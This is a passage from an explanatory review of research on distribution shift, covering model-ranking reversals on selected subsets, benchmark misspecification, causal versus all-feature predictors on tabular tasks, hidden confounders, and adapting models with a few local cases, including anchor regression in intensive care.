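| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour images, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Photographs from LabelMe (VLCS) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour images, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
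| Wild animals (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The rank correlation is positive for the sketches and hospital 5, so the reversal at these subset sizes may depend on a few unusual models. The evidence for a reversal is much stronger for the X-rays and comments.

*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), an MIT News article, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". This is close to true for a subset of 40,000 X-rays, or 56% of the total, where the correlation is −0.97 and the order of the models almost completely reverses. It is too strong for the largest subsets, where a correlation of −0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation between models, so the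 model that did best on the original data may still do fairly well.

### Whether the search creates the effect

One objection is that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues chose the subsets to show a negative correlation. With enough cases to choose from, a search could find some that the better models got wrong by chance, even if no model used a shortcut.

Testing on held-out models best addresses this. The researchers used 60% of the models to find each subset, 20% to tune the search and the last 20% to calculate the final correlation. Accidental errors in the first group would not recur in the last, so a negative correlation in the last group means that the better models share a weakness. However, the last group includes models closely related to those in the first, such as larger and smaller versions of the same network. When the researchers put each family of networks entirely in one group,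 the X-ray correlation changed in strength but remained negative.

Random subsets show that a smaller sample does not cause the reversal. For 55,000 randomly chosen X-rays, the correlation is 0.84, about the same as for the full collection.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also examined the cases that models most often get wrong, to check whether OODSelect had simply found difficult or mislabelled ones. For the 55,000 most misclassified X-rays, the correlation is also 0.84, so difficulty does not explain the reversal there. The comparison is less convincing for small subsets, where the correlation is often exactly zero, probably because every model gets nearly every case wrong, leaving no variation to correlate. It is also less convincing for the LabelMe photographs, where the correlation for the 800 most misclassified is −0.23, close to OODSelect's −0.33, so difficulty could explain much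 of that result.

Normal X-rays make up 39% of the selected set and 38% of the full collection, which suggests that the search did not get a negative correlation just by collecting normal X-rays. That could happen in a binary task if better models called more X-rays abnormal, because they would then make more mistakes on normal ones.

The controls tested new models on the same images. They show that the pattern is real for the selected X-rays, but not that a similar share of future patients would show it, or that a hospital could recognise those patients in advance. Running the same search on held-out images from the training domains would also help, because a model can improve on average while getting worse at some cases even without a move to a new hospital. Part of the effect may therefore be unrelated to distribution shift.

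A category of pleural conditions (problems with the lining around the lungs) appears in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full collection, and the mix of sexes and races also differs. These differences are statistically significant but too small to identify the shortcut. For photographs, the researchers asked AI models to describe what set the subsets apart. The answers included frost, motion blur and extreme close-ups, but the researchers did not find these descriptions consistent or robust.

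Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models without first training them on the home domains. These models showed no reversal, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00 on the OODSelect subsets. The other models' weakness may therefore come from what they learned from the home domains rather than from something odd about the images. The researchers warn against treating the result as evidence of robustness, because both sets of images may be new to the vision-language models, or both may have been in their training data.

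### Whether the benchmarks test the right kind of shift

If benchmark averages mostly reward shortcuts, a win for ordinary training is weak evidence against methods designed to remove them. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) formalize this argument. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the main condition is that the non-causal correlation reverses in the new domain, or at least becomes much less informative.

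In the coloured digits example, the colour shortcut can weaken in a new domain and still be more accurate than shape. Suppose that colour matches the label for 80% of images in the new domain. A rule based on colour is then 5 points less accurate than in training, but it still beats a rule based on shape, which is right 75% of the time in every domain. The colour rule would therefore rank first on a benchmark with this domain, as it did in training. The ranking changes only if colour matches the label for less than 75% of images.

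Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked leading datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line, and they call these datasets misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes diversity shift, where new domains contain unfamiliar features, from correlation shift, where a feature's relationship with the label changes, as in the coloured digits. Most earlier research used datasets dominated by diversity shift.

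Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a collection of lung images in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would score well on a test set where most sick patients have one, but it could miss patients who haven't been diagnosed yet. Like the antibiotics order in the first Epic sepsis model, the tube is a consequence of medical care.

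Such benchmarks may still represent ordinary use. The WILDS developers chose their tasks for realism, and if most real shifts leave shortcuts partly predictive, a test in which ordinary training does best is an accurate guide to most deployments. In the invented example, a hospital that must use one model for everyone would correctly diagnose more patients with model B than with model A. On this view, a correlation is not spurious if it still improves predictions on average in the new domain.

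Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that an average can hide lasting harm to particular groups. An association between gender and occupation may exist in both the old and new data, so a model that uses it can score well on both and still predict poorly for people who don't fit the association. As in the worst-case theorem, the choice between the two models depends on whether the user cares more about average performance or about the people for whom the model performs worst. Most benchmark rankings use the average, though some WILDS tasks score a model on its worst region.

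Choosing only benchmarks where models' accuracies on the original and shifted data do not fall along a line would also bias the comparison. It would favour the shifts that causal methods should handle best, without showing how often those shifts occur. The absence of a line also does not prove that a shortcut is responsible. Miller and colleagues suggest that the scatter on Camelyon17 may partly reflect the similarity between images from the same slide or hospital.

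Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest building benchmarks from natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change correlations. Such benchmarks would support causal methods only if those methods beat ordinary training when developers choose settings without test data. Camelyon17 tests models on images from a new hospital, and their accuracy at the training hospitals does not clearly track their accuracy at the new one. Even so, the causal method IRM did not beat ordinary training on Camelyon17 in the WILDS comparison.

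## Causal features against all features on sixteen prediction tasks

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt sorted features by hand, gave only the causal ones to ordinary models, and measured how well those models did in a new domain. This is a more direct test than most benchmark comparisons, which test algorithms such as IRM that have to find the stable features themselves. The study covers 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks on tabular data, 14 from TableShift and 2 from earlier research.

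### Sorting the features

Nastl and Hardt consulted medical and social research, government sources and a medical practitioner. They used these definitions:

- A causal feature almost certainly affects the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it.
- The arguably causal features include all the causal ones, plus any that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them.
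- An anti-causal feature is almost certainly an effect of the outcome, and it is hard to argue the reverse.

In the diabetes task, models train on white Americans and predict for Americans of other races. The 25 features divide as follows.

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Causal (4) | Sex, education, marital status, having ever smoked 100 cigarettes |
| Other arguably causal (13) | Body mass index (two versions), income, current smoking, fruit, vegetables, alcohol (two measures), exercise, mental health, physical health, check-ups, care the person could not afford |
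| Anti-causal (6) | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, recent cholesterol test, heart disease, stroke, health insurance |
| Neither (2) | State, survey year |

Body mass index is only arguably causal because insulin treatment can make people gain weight. Health insurance counts as an effect because the cost of treating diabetes encourages people to get insured.

For each group of features, Nastl and Hardt trained up to 23 methods, including decision trees, neural networks and causal methods such as IRM and REx. They tried 50 settings per method and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. They trained 42,000 models for the main comparison and another 468,000 for further checks.

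### All features did at least as well in every task

In all 16 tasks, models using all the features were at least as accurate, up to error bars, as models using either causal selection, both in the training domains and in the new one. Models using the arguably causal features also did at least as well as models using the smaller causal set in all 16 tasks.

The abstract describes models with all features as better "without exception", but some results are close to ties. In the diabetes task, models with every selection of features were right for about 87% to 88% of people in the training domain and about 83% in the new one. In a task about lead in children's blood, balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on positive and on negative cases) was within a few points of 50% for every selection, so no model learned much. The income task shows a real difference. Guessing the majority outcome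 is right for roughly 60% of people in the new region, and the best models with all features were right for roughly 80%.

In 7 of the 16 tasks, models with only causal features did little more than guess the majority outcome. This makes their shift gaps hard to interpret, because the accuracy of a model that predicts the same outcome for everyone changes only when that outcome becomes more or less common. In the income task, that change alone lowers accuracy by 7.7 points. Models with all features had a significantly smaller shift gap than models with only causal features in 7 tasks. The causal models had a smaller gap only for deaths in hospital, where the causal model predicted that every patient would survive.

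Five tasks had anti-causal features. In the training domain, models using only these features did no better than always guessing the majority class, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding these features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. This fits the earlier linear example, in which adding an effect of the outcome to its causes could make predictions more accurate.

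Eight tasks had enough training domains to run the causal methods. On these tasks, IRM, REx and three similar methods never improved on ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the causal methods, which all train neural networks. They were compared with the best results from 17 other methods, including decision trees, which often do very well on tabular data. The rule for choosing settings also favours models that do well in the training domains.

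### Letting algorithms choose the causes

Nastl and Hardt also used algorithms to select the causal features. Invariant causal prediction could run on six tasks. In four of them (food stamps, income, college completion and hospital readmission), it found no stable set of features. In the voting task, it identified no causes. For unemployment, it returned two features, but one of them, whether the person had worked in the past week, is a consequence of being unemployed.

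The four rejections matter for the theory because they suggest that the available features had no fully stable relationship with the outcome, even within the training data. But the test may be too strict to settle this, because Nastl and Hardt ran it on large samples (121,154 people for income), where it can detect differences too small to affect predictions.

Two older algorithms look for causes in patterns of statistical independence. One found causes in 4 of the 14 tasks it could run on, and the other, which allows for hidden confounders, found them in 1 of 14. Both selected high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, although Nastl and Hardt classify it as an effect. No algorithm selected features that did better than the full set.

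The researchers checked whether one misclassified feature could explain the results by removing causal features one at a time and adding features to the arguably causal set one at a time. They also tried 500 random sets of features in each of 14 tasks. With one exception, no smaller set significantly outperformed the full set in the new domain.

The exception was ASSISTments, an online learning tool, where the task is to predict whether a student answers a problem correctly at the first attempt. Removing the feature that records which skill a problem tests, such as rounding, made models more accurate in new schools. The skill clearly affects whether a student answers correctly, so dropping a cause improved generalisation. Nastl and Hardt do not explain this, but they note that the mix of skills differs considerably between the training and test schools. The models may have learned poor rules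 for skills that were rare in training, which would explain why a causal feature reduced accuracy under this covariate shift.

### No task crosses a national border

The table shows how the study divides each dataset into domains, and how many features each selection contains.

| Outcome | What separates the domains | All | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives food stamps | US region | 28 | 25 | 12 |
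| Income of at least $56,000 | US region | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voted for president | US region | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Correct first answer (ASSISTments) | School | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Public health insurance | Disability | 19 | 16 | 8 |
| Unemployed | Education | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| High blood pressure | Body mass index | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Low college completion rate | Type of college | 118 | 34 | 11 |
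| Long stay in intensive care | Type of insurance | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | Type of insurance | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Readmission to hospital | Source of admission | 46 | 42 | 5 |
| High lead level in a child's blood | Household poverty | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Sepsis | Time in intensive care | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| Heavy use of health care | Type of insurance | 218 | 129 | 20 |
| Income at least three times the poverty line | Citizenship | 54 | 43 | 15 |

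Only four tasks separate the domains by place, and none compares two countries. The study is therefore good evidence about moving a model between groups, regions and institutions in the United States, but only indirect evidence about moving it between countries, such as from Ghana to Bolivia.

Some of these shifts may also be too mild for causal features to help. The minimax theorem allows the features to change without limit. Nastl and Hardt simulated data with causes, effects, confounders and a spurious feature, then shifted one type of variable at a time. The causal features performed better only when the shift was strong and affected only the effects of the outcome.

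The strength of the real shifts is hard to judge. The study measures concept shift in each task, but the values range from 0.01 to about 47 billion, so they clearly depend on the scale of the data and cannot be used to rank the tasks. The anti-causal features did extremely poorly in two new domains, which is better evidence that at least some of the shifts were large. Adding those features still helped in both domains.

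Nastl and Hardt suggest two medical problems where causal knowledge might matter more. In data from 78 American hospitals, pneumonia patients with asthma had an unusually low risk of death because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model trained on these records could recommend treating them at home, where they would not get that care. The second problem comes from a hospital database whose record system changed in 2008. Models trained on the raw measurements became much less accurate after the change, but models that used measurements grouped into clinical concepts lost little accuracy. This supports causal modelling only if the grouped concepts reflect causes better than the raw data do. Grouping may just have hidden a change in how the hospital recorded the same quantity.

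### Whether the study used the true causes

In the two intensive-care tasks, the five causal features are age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, none of which measures how ill a patient is. Vital signs and laboratory results are only in the larger selection because they are partly proxies for the patient's health. The causal features for income are age, sex, race and place of birth. Education, occupation and working hours are left out because income may affect them too. With so many likely causes missing, it is not surprising that the strictly causal models often just predicted the most common outcome.

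The arguably causal selection has the opposite problem. In seven tasks it omits at most four features, so its performance can hardly differ from that of the full set. It may also contain effects of the outcome, which a theorist would want to exclude.

Some of the feature classifications are also debatable. Nastl and Hardt classify the number of attempts a student makes at a problem as a cause of whether the first attempt is correct. The number of attempts looks more like an effect, because a student who gets the answer right has no reason to try again. The robustness checks cover one such mistake at a time, but not several in the same task.

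Even if the features were sorted perfectly, causes that nobody recorded would still be missing. The diabetes data have no age variable, although diabetes becomes much more common with age. Marital status may partly act as a proxy for age, since widowed people tend to be older. If so, the relationship between this "causal" feature and diabetes would change in a population with different marriage patterns.

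Some of the splits themselves create a missing cause. In the blood pressure task, models train on people who are underweight or of normal weight and are tested on people who are overweight or obese. Higher weight raises blood pressure, but the size of that effect across the whole range cannot be estimated from the training data, so the outcome's baseline changes in the new domain. In the linear example, this kind of change hurt the parents-only model most.

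The study is therefore a poor test of the theorem, which assumes a complete set of causes and a stable outcome mechanism, but a much better test of the practical advice to keep only the causal features. A developer following that advice would also have an incomplete dataset and have to judge which features are causal. On these tasks, following the advice brought no benefit and often reduced accuracy.

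### When every domain has the same best rule

Nastl and Hardt give a simple argument for why all features might do best. Suppose that each domain contains the same kinds of people in different proportions. If p(x) is how common the features x are in the old domain and q(x) how common they are in the new one, then

q(x) = w(x) · p(x), with w(x) > 0

and P(Y|X) is the same in both. The most accurate guess for people with features x is whatever outcome more than half of them have. The weight w(x) changes how many such people there are but not which guess is best, so both domains have the same best rule.

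Leaving out features cannot help, for the same reason. Suppose 70% of people with a certain symptom have a disease, and 20% of people without it do. A rule that ignores the symptom must give both groups the same answer, so it is worse than the full rule in every domain that contains both groups. This holds whether the symptom is a cause of the disease, an effect of it or neither.

The condition is covariate shift between overlapping populations. If the weights also depended on the outcome, P(Y|X) would change (concept shift) and the argument would fail. The decomposition studies attributed most of the large losses between American states to concept shift, so the condition probably does not hold exactly in the regional tasks.

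However, yes-or-no accuracy can miss much of the concept shift. If the risk for some group rises from 10% to 40%, "no" is still the best guess. The change would matter to a hospital that acts on the predicted probability, as with the sepsis alerts. Models using all features might still beat those using only causal features if they were tested on probabilities, but Nastl and Hardt's accuracy results don't establish that.

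### Hidden confounders and their proxies

Reddy and colleagues (ICLR 2026) instead attribute the success of ordinary training and of non-causal features to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between domains. For example, a state's economic policy may affect both household income and who receives food stamps.

Their theory uses mutual information. I(A; B) is the amount that knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and it is zero if the two are unrelated. Let Z be the features a model extracts from the data, Ŷ its prediction and E the domain. Then Reddy and colleagues show that

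I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Z; Y | E) + ½[I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | Z)] + ½[I(Z; E) − I(Z; E | Y)] − I(Z; Y | Ŷ)

The left side is how much information the prediction gives about the outcome. The term I(Z; Y | E) on the right is how much information the features give about the outcome within a domain. The first bracket is the difference in outcomes between domains minus concept shift. The second bracket is the difference in features between domains minus the part that remains among people with the same outcome. The last term is the information in the features that the prediction does not use.

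Reddy and colleagues then argue that if a hidden confounder affects both the features and the outcome, the brackets cancel, leaving

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Z; Y | E) − I(Z; Y | Ŷ)

On this view, a model should learn the relationship within each domain as well as it can. Making its features similar across domains, as IRM and related methods try to do, would not help.

The brackets do not cancel in general. Suppose that 99% of children in country A and 1% in country B have malaria, which nobody records. Fever and anaemia each match a child's malaria status 99% of the time, and fever has a negligible effect on anaemia. If the countries are equally large, fever provides 0.86 bits of information about anaemia across the two combined, where one bit would settle a yes-or-no question with equal odds. Within either country it provides only 0.04 bits, because almost all children there have the same anaemia status.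 If the brackets cancelled, the two figures would be equal.

The measurements on real data are not convincing evidence of hidden confounding either. Reddy and colleagues report a concept shift, I(Y; E | X), of 1.88 to 2.13 in seven of the eight tasks they took from Nastl and Hardt. A yes-or-no outcome contains at most one bit of information, so these estimates must be too high. Even accurate estimates would not prove hidden confounding, because differences between states in benefit rules and in the mix of people would produce the same shifts without it.

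The idea that non-causal features can stand in for a hidden confounder does not depend on the cancellation. Reddy and colleagues illustrate the problem with a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds inside every group reverses when the groups are pooled. The following numbers are invented. A hidden variable H equals 0, 5 and 10 in three training countries. A feature X averages H in each country and has a variance of 1, and the outcome is

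Y = X − 2H

Within each country, Y rises by one unit for every unit of X. But countries with a high X have a much lower Y, so a regression on the pooled data gives X a weight of −0.89. A rule can recover the right relationship by also using the country's average of X, because that average equals H in training. It can instead use a proxy for H, which is another recorded feature that H influences.

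The table gives each rule's average squared error in two possible new countries where X averages 15. In one, H is 15, and in the other, H is 0 and X is high for an unrelated reason. For simplicity, the proxy is perfectly accurate.

| Rule | H is 15 | H is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled regression on X | 4.8 | 837 |
| Causal effect of X, with the average training baseline | 400 | 100 |
| X and the country's average of X | 0 | 900 |
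| X and a proxy for H | 0 | 0 |

The causal rule has the right slope, but it cannot account for H lowering the outcome. In the country where H is 15, even the pooled regression, with its reversed slope, is far more accurate than the causal rule. The country's average works perfectly if it still reflects H but fails badly otherwise. It also requires unlabelled data from the new country, so using it is a form of domain adaptation. The proxy works in both countries because it measures H itself, but if something else raised the proxy by t, the error would be 4t².

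Several of the useful non-causal features in Nastl and Hardt's study look like proxies of this kind. Removing marital status, health insurance from an employer or the survey year significantly reduced accuracy in the income task. The researchers suggest that such features reflect a person's economic and social circumstances. Removing the state where a person lives had the same effect in the blood pressure task. State can serve as a proxy there because people from the same states appear in both domains. If the model were used in a new country, the place names would be absent from its training data.

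Reddy and colleagues also compared the three nested feature sets on the eight tasks, so their study is a partial replication. The table shows average accuracy in the new domains. Group DRO trains a model to reduce error on the group where error is largest.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
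| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The strictly causal features gave the worst results for every method. Three of the five methods did slightly better with the arguably causal features than with all features, and XGBoost gained only 0.3 points from adding the remaining features. These small differences could easily be noise, because each result is an average over five random settings, without tuning. Most of the improvement over the strictly causal features comes from adding features that may well be causes. This is at least as much evidence that the strict selection was too narrow as it is that non-causal features are valuable.

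Like the causal view, the hidden-confounder account assumes a stable relationship, in that the distribution of the features and the outcome given H is the same everywhere. Because nobody observes H, a developer looks for features that reveal it instead of looking for causal parents. A good enough proxy restores invariance, as in the last row of the invented example, but the invariant set then contains a feature that does not cause the outcome. Under this account, a developer without such a proxy should learn a separate relationship for each domain, but has little to work with in a country that has supplied no outcomes.

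Other researchers start from the same diagnosis but recommend nearly the opposite. *Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting* (2026) modifies a decision-tree method so that it learns more slowly from patterns shared by many features, where a confounder's influence should be strongest. Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Boosted Control Functions*, still aim for invariance but define a stronger version meant to hold under hidden confounding. The invented example shows how both sides could be right in different countries. Using the confounded patterns helps if H changes and the features reveal the change, but suppressing them is safer if the features change for other reasons. A developer would need to know which is more likely, and the training data may not show this.

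### Causal guidance for building new features

A more favourable result for causal methods comes from Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, who use causal structure to build new features out of old ones, for example by multiplying two columns or taking a logarithm. Their method works in these steps:

1. Estimate a causal graph from the training data with an algorithm that assumes linear relationships and no hidden confounders.
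2. Sort the features into direct causes of the outcome, indirect causes and all others.
3. Train three software agents by trial and error. One picks a group of features, another picks an operation, and the last picks a second group if the operation needs one.
4. Reward the agents for improving accuracy on held-out training data, with a bonus for using likely causes and a penalty for complicated features.

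Malarkkan and colleagues tested CAFE on three shifts in American census data, from California to Texas, from California to Ohio, and from 2014 to 2018. Its models kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of their original performance. In two of the three shifts, a rival method that builds features without causal guidance did worse on the new data than a model using the original columns. When the researchers artificially altered the distribution of the features, CAFE's performance fell about a quarter to a third as much as the strongest rivals' did.

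These results don't contradict Nastl and Hardt, because CAFE never restricts a model to causal features. Its agents can still use features in the "other" group whenever they improve predictions. The experiment also compares CAFE mainly with other ways of building features, so it mostly shows that one such method is more robust than another. Testing Nastl and Hardt's claim would require comparing the same kind of model with and without the non-causal features.

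The percentages are also hard to compare with theirs because, as with shift gaps, a model can keep more of its original performance and still be less accurate in the new domain. It is also unclear how much the causal graph contributes. When Malarkkan and colleagues replaced it with groups based on correlation, performance fell by 8% on one dataset and 3% on another, but those tests used new examples from the same source. The advantage under distribution shift could come partly from the penalty on complicated features, which would discourage fragile combinations even if the estimated graph were wrong. Testing the correlation-based version on the shift from California to Texas would help separate the graph's effect from the penalty's.

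## Causal knowledge combined with a few local examples

A few labelled cases from a new country can show what the training data cannot, such as whether a symptom still predicts the disease there. But a developer could use the same cases to correct the old model or train a new one without knowing anything about causes. Causal knowledge is useful here only if using it gives better predictions than these methods do with the same cases.

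Kostin and colleagues study this question for linear models, with plenty of data from the old domain and a few labelled cases from the new one. They represent causal knowledge as a list of feature sets that might be stable. If there are no hidden confounders, knowing the causal graph and which mechanisms changed is enough to cut the list to one set. Knowing only part of the graph leaves several sets, and knowing nothing leaves every subset of the features.

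### Choosing from a list of candidates

Their procedure uses the local cases to choose from this list:

1. Train one model on the old domain's data for each feature set on the list, and add a model that uses all the features.
2. Split the local cases into two halves, and train a model with all d features on the first half (the local model).
3. Discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from the local model's. The permitted average squared difference is proportional to d/n, where n is the number of local cases, because the local model's own error is about that large. If no candidate is left, use the local model.
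4. On the second half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average, for example by giving more weight to those with smaller errors.
5. Discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from this average. The permitted difference is now proportional to log(m)/n, where m is the number of candidates left.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until a round discards nothing, then use the average. If a round would discard every candidate, use the one closest to the average.

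The third step guards against negative transfer, where using outside data makes predictions worse. If the outcome arises differently in the new country, every candidate may be wrong. With enough local cases, this step then leaves only the local model.

Picking the candidate with the smallest error on the local cases is simpler than taking a weighted average, but with few cases a poor candidate can easily have the smallest error by luck. With m candidates and n local cases, the general guarantee for picking one candidate allows an extra error of about √(log(m)/n), compared with log(m)/n for a good weighted average. For 16 candidates and 100 local cases, these are 0.17 and 0.03, ignoring constants.

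### How many local cases are enough

Let Δ be the difference between two candidates' average squared errors in the new domain. Kostin and colleagues prove that about 1/Δ local cases are enough to do as well as the better candidate, provided that this candidate is close to the best possible linear rule and the old domain supplied enough data. They also prove that no method can manage with many fewer. If the number of local cases is below a certain constant divided by Δ, every method has some domains where it runs a fixed chance of an excess error of at least Δ/8.

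For a longer list, the guarantee is

excess error ≤ min{ C · d/n, ε + M }

The excess error is how much the procedure's error exceeds that of the best linear rule for the new domain. The first term is the usual guarantee for training on local cases alone, where C is a constant. In the second term, ε is the best candidate's excess error, and M allows for worse candidates that the local cases cannot yet rule out. M is zero if the other candidates are bad enough to rule out and the old domain's data are unlimited.

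The guarantee requires at least about d · log(d) local cases, where d is the number of features, so it does not cover a hospital with 40 features and ten patients. But this minimum does not depend on how accurate the model has to be. To get within 0.01 of the best rule with 40 features, local training needs about 40/0.01 = 4,000 cases. The procedure needs about 150 if one candidate is good enough and clearly better than the others. Both figures leave out constants, so only the contrast between them is informative.

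In the earlier linear example, where three baselines rise by t, the model with all four features has an error of 1/3 + t²/9 and the best stable model has an error of 1/2. When t is 3, the errors differ by 0.83, so a handful of local cases should be enough to tell which model is better. When t is 1.2, they differ by only 0.007 and the same rule gives about 150 cases, but choosing the wrong model would add only 0.007 to the error.

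Kostin and colleagues prove that in linear systems where the new domain adds a shift to some variables, the errors of unstable models grow with the square of the shift, while those of stable models don't change. They conclude that causal knowledge is particularly useful when shifts are large.

In their simulations of the linear example, however, the procedure reached an error of about 0.50 when the shift was large, even when it started from all 16 subsets of the features, which requires no causal knowledge. A large shift makes a stable model valuable but also easy to find with a few local cases. The length of the starting list mattered most for medium shifts. With four local cases, the procedure did worse there than the best stable model, and it did even worse with longer lists. With eight cases, it came much closer to the best stable model.

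With 40 features, there are too many subsets to try them all, so some causal knowledge is needed to shorten the list. Even complete knowledge may not shorten it enough. Kostin and colleagues construct a case with d features in which all but one are causes, and only the remaining feature's mechanism changes. A list certain to include the best feature set, whatever form the change takes, still needs more than 2^(d−1) sets, which is about 550 billion for 40 features.

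### A light tunnel and ten genes

Kostin and colleagues tested the procedure on measurements from a light tunnel, a physical device with a coloured lamp, two polarising filters and several sensors. Its causal graph is known from physics, and experimenters can change one part at a time. The task was to predict one sensor's reading from eight other variables. Kostin and colleagues left out some variables, including the filter angles, so that these acted as hidden confounders.

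They used three training domains with 10,000 measurements each and a new domain where a change to another setting had strongly shifted the data. Their list contained every feature set that passed the stability test of invariant causal prediction. Over 50 runs, ordinary training on the old domains had the largest error in the new one, followed by anchor regression and then invariant causal prediction. The new procedure had a low error with few local cases. As the number of local cases grew, it also did better than picking the candidate with the smallest local error.

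A second test used CLIP features of photographs from inside the tunnel to predict the lamp's brightness. The 21 candidates came from ordinary training, IRM and group DRO, each applied to the seven possible combinations of three training domains. When trained on all three domains, the three methods produced very similar models, all with large errors in the new domain. Only the procedure moved successfully from the best candidate to the local model as local cases accumulated. Picking the candidate with the smallest local error sometimes did worse than local training. This test had only five runs, and the candidates did not come from a causal graph, so it is stronger evidence for the selection procedure than for the value of causal knowledge.

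The gene data came from human cells in which researchers had suppressed one gene at a time. The task was to predict one gene's activity from that of nine others. Kostin and colleagues trained on unaltered cells and three kinds of altered cells, and tested on the kind that differed most. Invariant causal prediction accepted no feature set, even when they ran it on fewer domains. They attribute this to unmeasured genes and possibly non-linear relationships.

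They therefore started from all 512 subsets of the nine genes and gave the procedure between 5 and 60 local cells. Any success the procedure has on these data comes from testing feature sets on local cells, because the search for stable relationships contributed nothing. The same search had failed on most of the social and medical tasks where Nastl and Hardt tried it.

In all these experiments, Kostin and colleagues used the local cases to estimate the thresholds for discarding candidates. They note that these thresholds may not meet the theorem's conditions, so its guarantee may not cover the practical version of the procedure they tested.

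### Anchor regression in intensive care

Anchor regression, which penalises a model for predicting too high in some training domains and too low in others, has had a much larger medical test. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) combined nine databases with about 400,000 patients. Four American databases contain about 304,000 of these patients. The others come from Switzerland (34,000), Austria (21,000), the Netherlands (20,000) and China (two databases, 15,000).

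The models predicted circulatory failure within 8 hours, acute kidney injury within 48 hours, and blood levels of lactate 4 hours ahead and creatinine 24 hours ahead. Lactate rises when tissues lack oxygen, and creatinine rises when the kidneys fail. Londschien and colleagues used linear anchor regression and a new version built from decision trees. They trained on five databases and tested on a sixth, then trained on all six and tested on three more that they expected to be especially different. Those three covered 12 hospitals around Chicago, a Chinese children's hospital, and patients with suspected infections at another Chinese hospital.

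Without any data from the new hospital, the penalty brought small gains on some databases. For creatinine, the tree models' squared error fell by about 1% on four of the nine databases and by about 3% at the children's hospital. The linear models improved by 1% to 3% on the Austrian database and the two Chinese ones. For kidney injury, a measure of how well the model finds rare cases improved by about 1% on some databases and about 4% at the children's hospital. Gains for the other two outcomes were also uneven and often largest on the three unusual databases.

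A gain of 1% can still match the benefit of data from many more patients. Londschien and colleagues calculated how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model of its own, and in several cases anchor regression roughly doubled that number. Once a local model is that good, each extra patient improves it only slightly, so even a small gain in accuracy requires many more patients.

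These figures show what the penalty can achieve with a well-chosen weight γ. To choose γ without data from the new hospital, the researchers left out each training database in turn. This usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which they consider too small for the unusual databases. Setting γ from a guess about the size of the shift is also difficult, because the best value depends on the ordinary penalty on large coefficients too. In the linear models, multiplying that penalty by ten divided the best γ by about ten.

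It is also unclear whether the gains come from the causal reasoning behind the method. The theory assumes that the patient's condition does not affect the anchor, which in the results above was the database. Londschien and colleagues also tried using diagnosis codes, which hospitals usually assign at the end of a stay, and even each patient's identity as anchors. Both could still improve predictions. They take this as a sign that the method tolerates violations of its assumptions. Part of the gain may instead come from a general stabilising effect largely unrelated to differences between hospitals.

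### What outside patients are worth

Once a hospital has some outcomes of its own, it can adjust the outside model. For linear models, Londschien and colleagues find the weights β that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − xᵢβ)² + α · ‖β − β_old‖²

The first term is the error on local patients, and the second penalises moving away from the old weights. A large α keeps the model close to the old one, and a small α lets it fit the local data more closely. For tree models, the method keeps each tree's splitting rules and updates only the values at the ends of its branches, by mixing the old values with local ones.

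The best strategy depends on how many local patients the hospital has. If it has very few, adjusting the outside model does more harm than good, so the hospital should use it unchanged. If it has more, it should adjust the outside model. Once it has enough to train its own model, it should do that and ignore the outside data.

For five of the six main databases, the outside data were worth about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, which is how many a hospital would need to train an equally good tree model without them. Outside data stopped helping once a hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. These values were generally lower for the Austrian database and the three unusual ones. At the children's hospital, outside data were worth only about 100 local patients for predicting lactate or creatinine.

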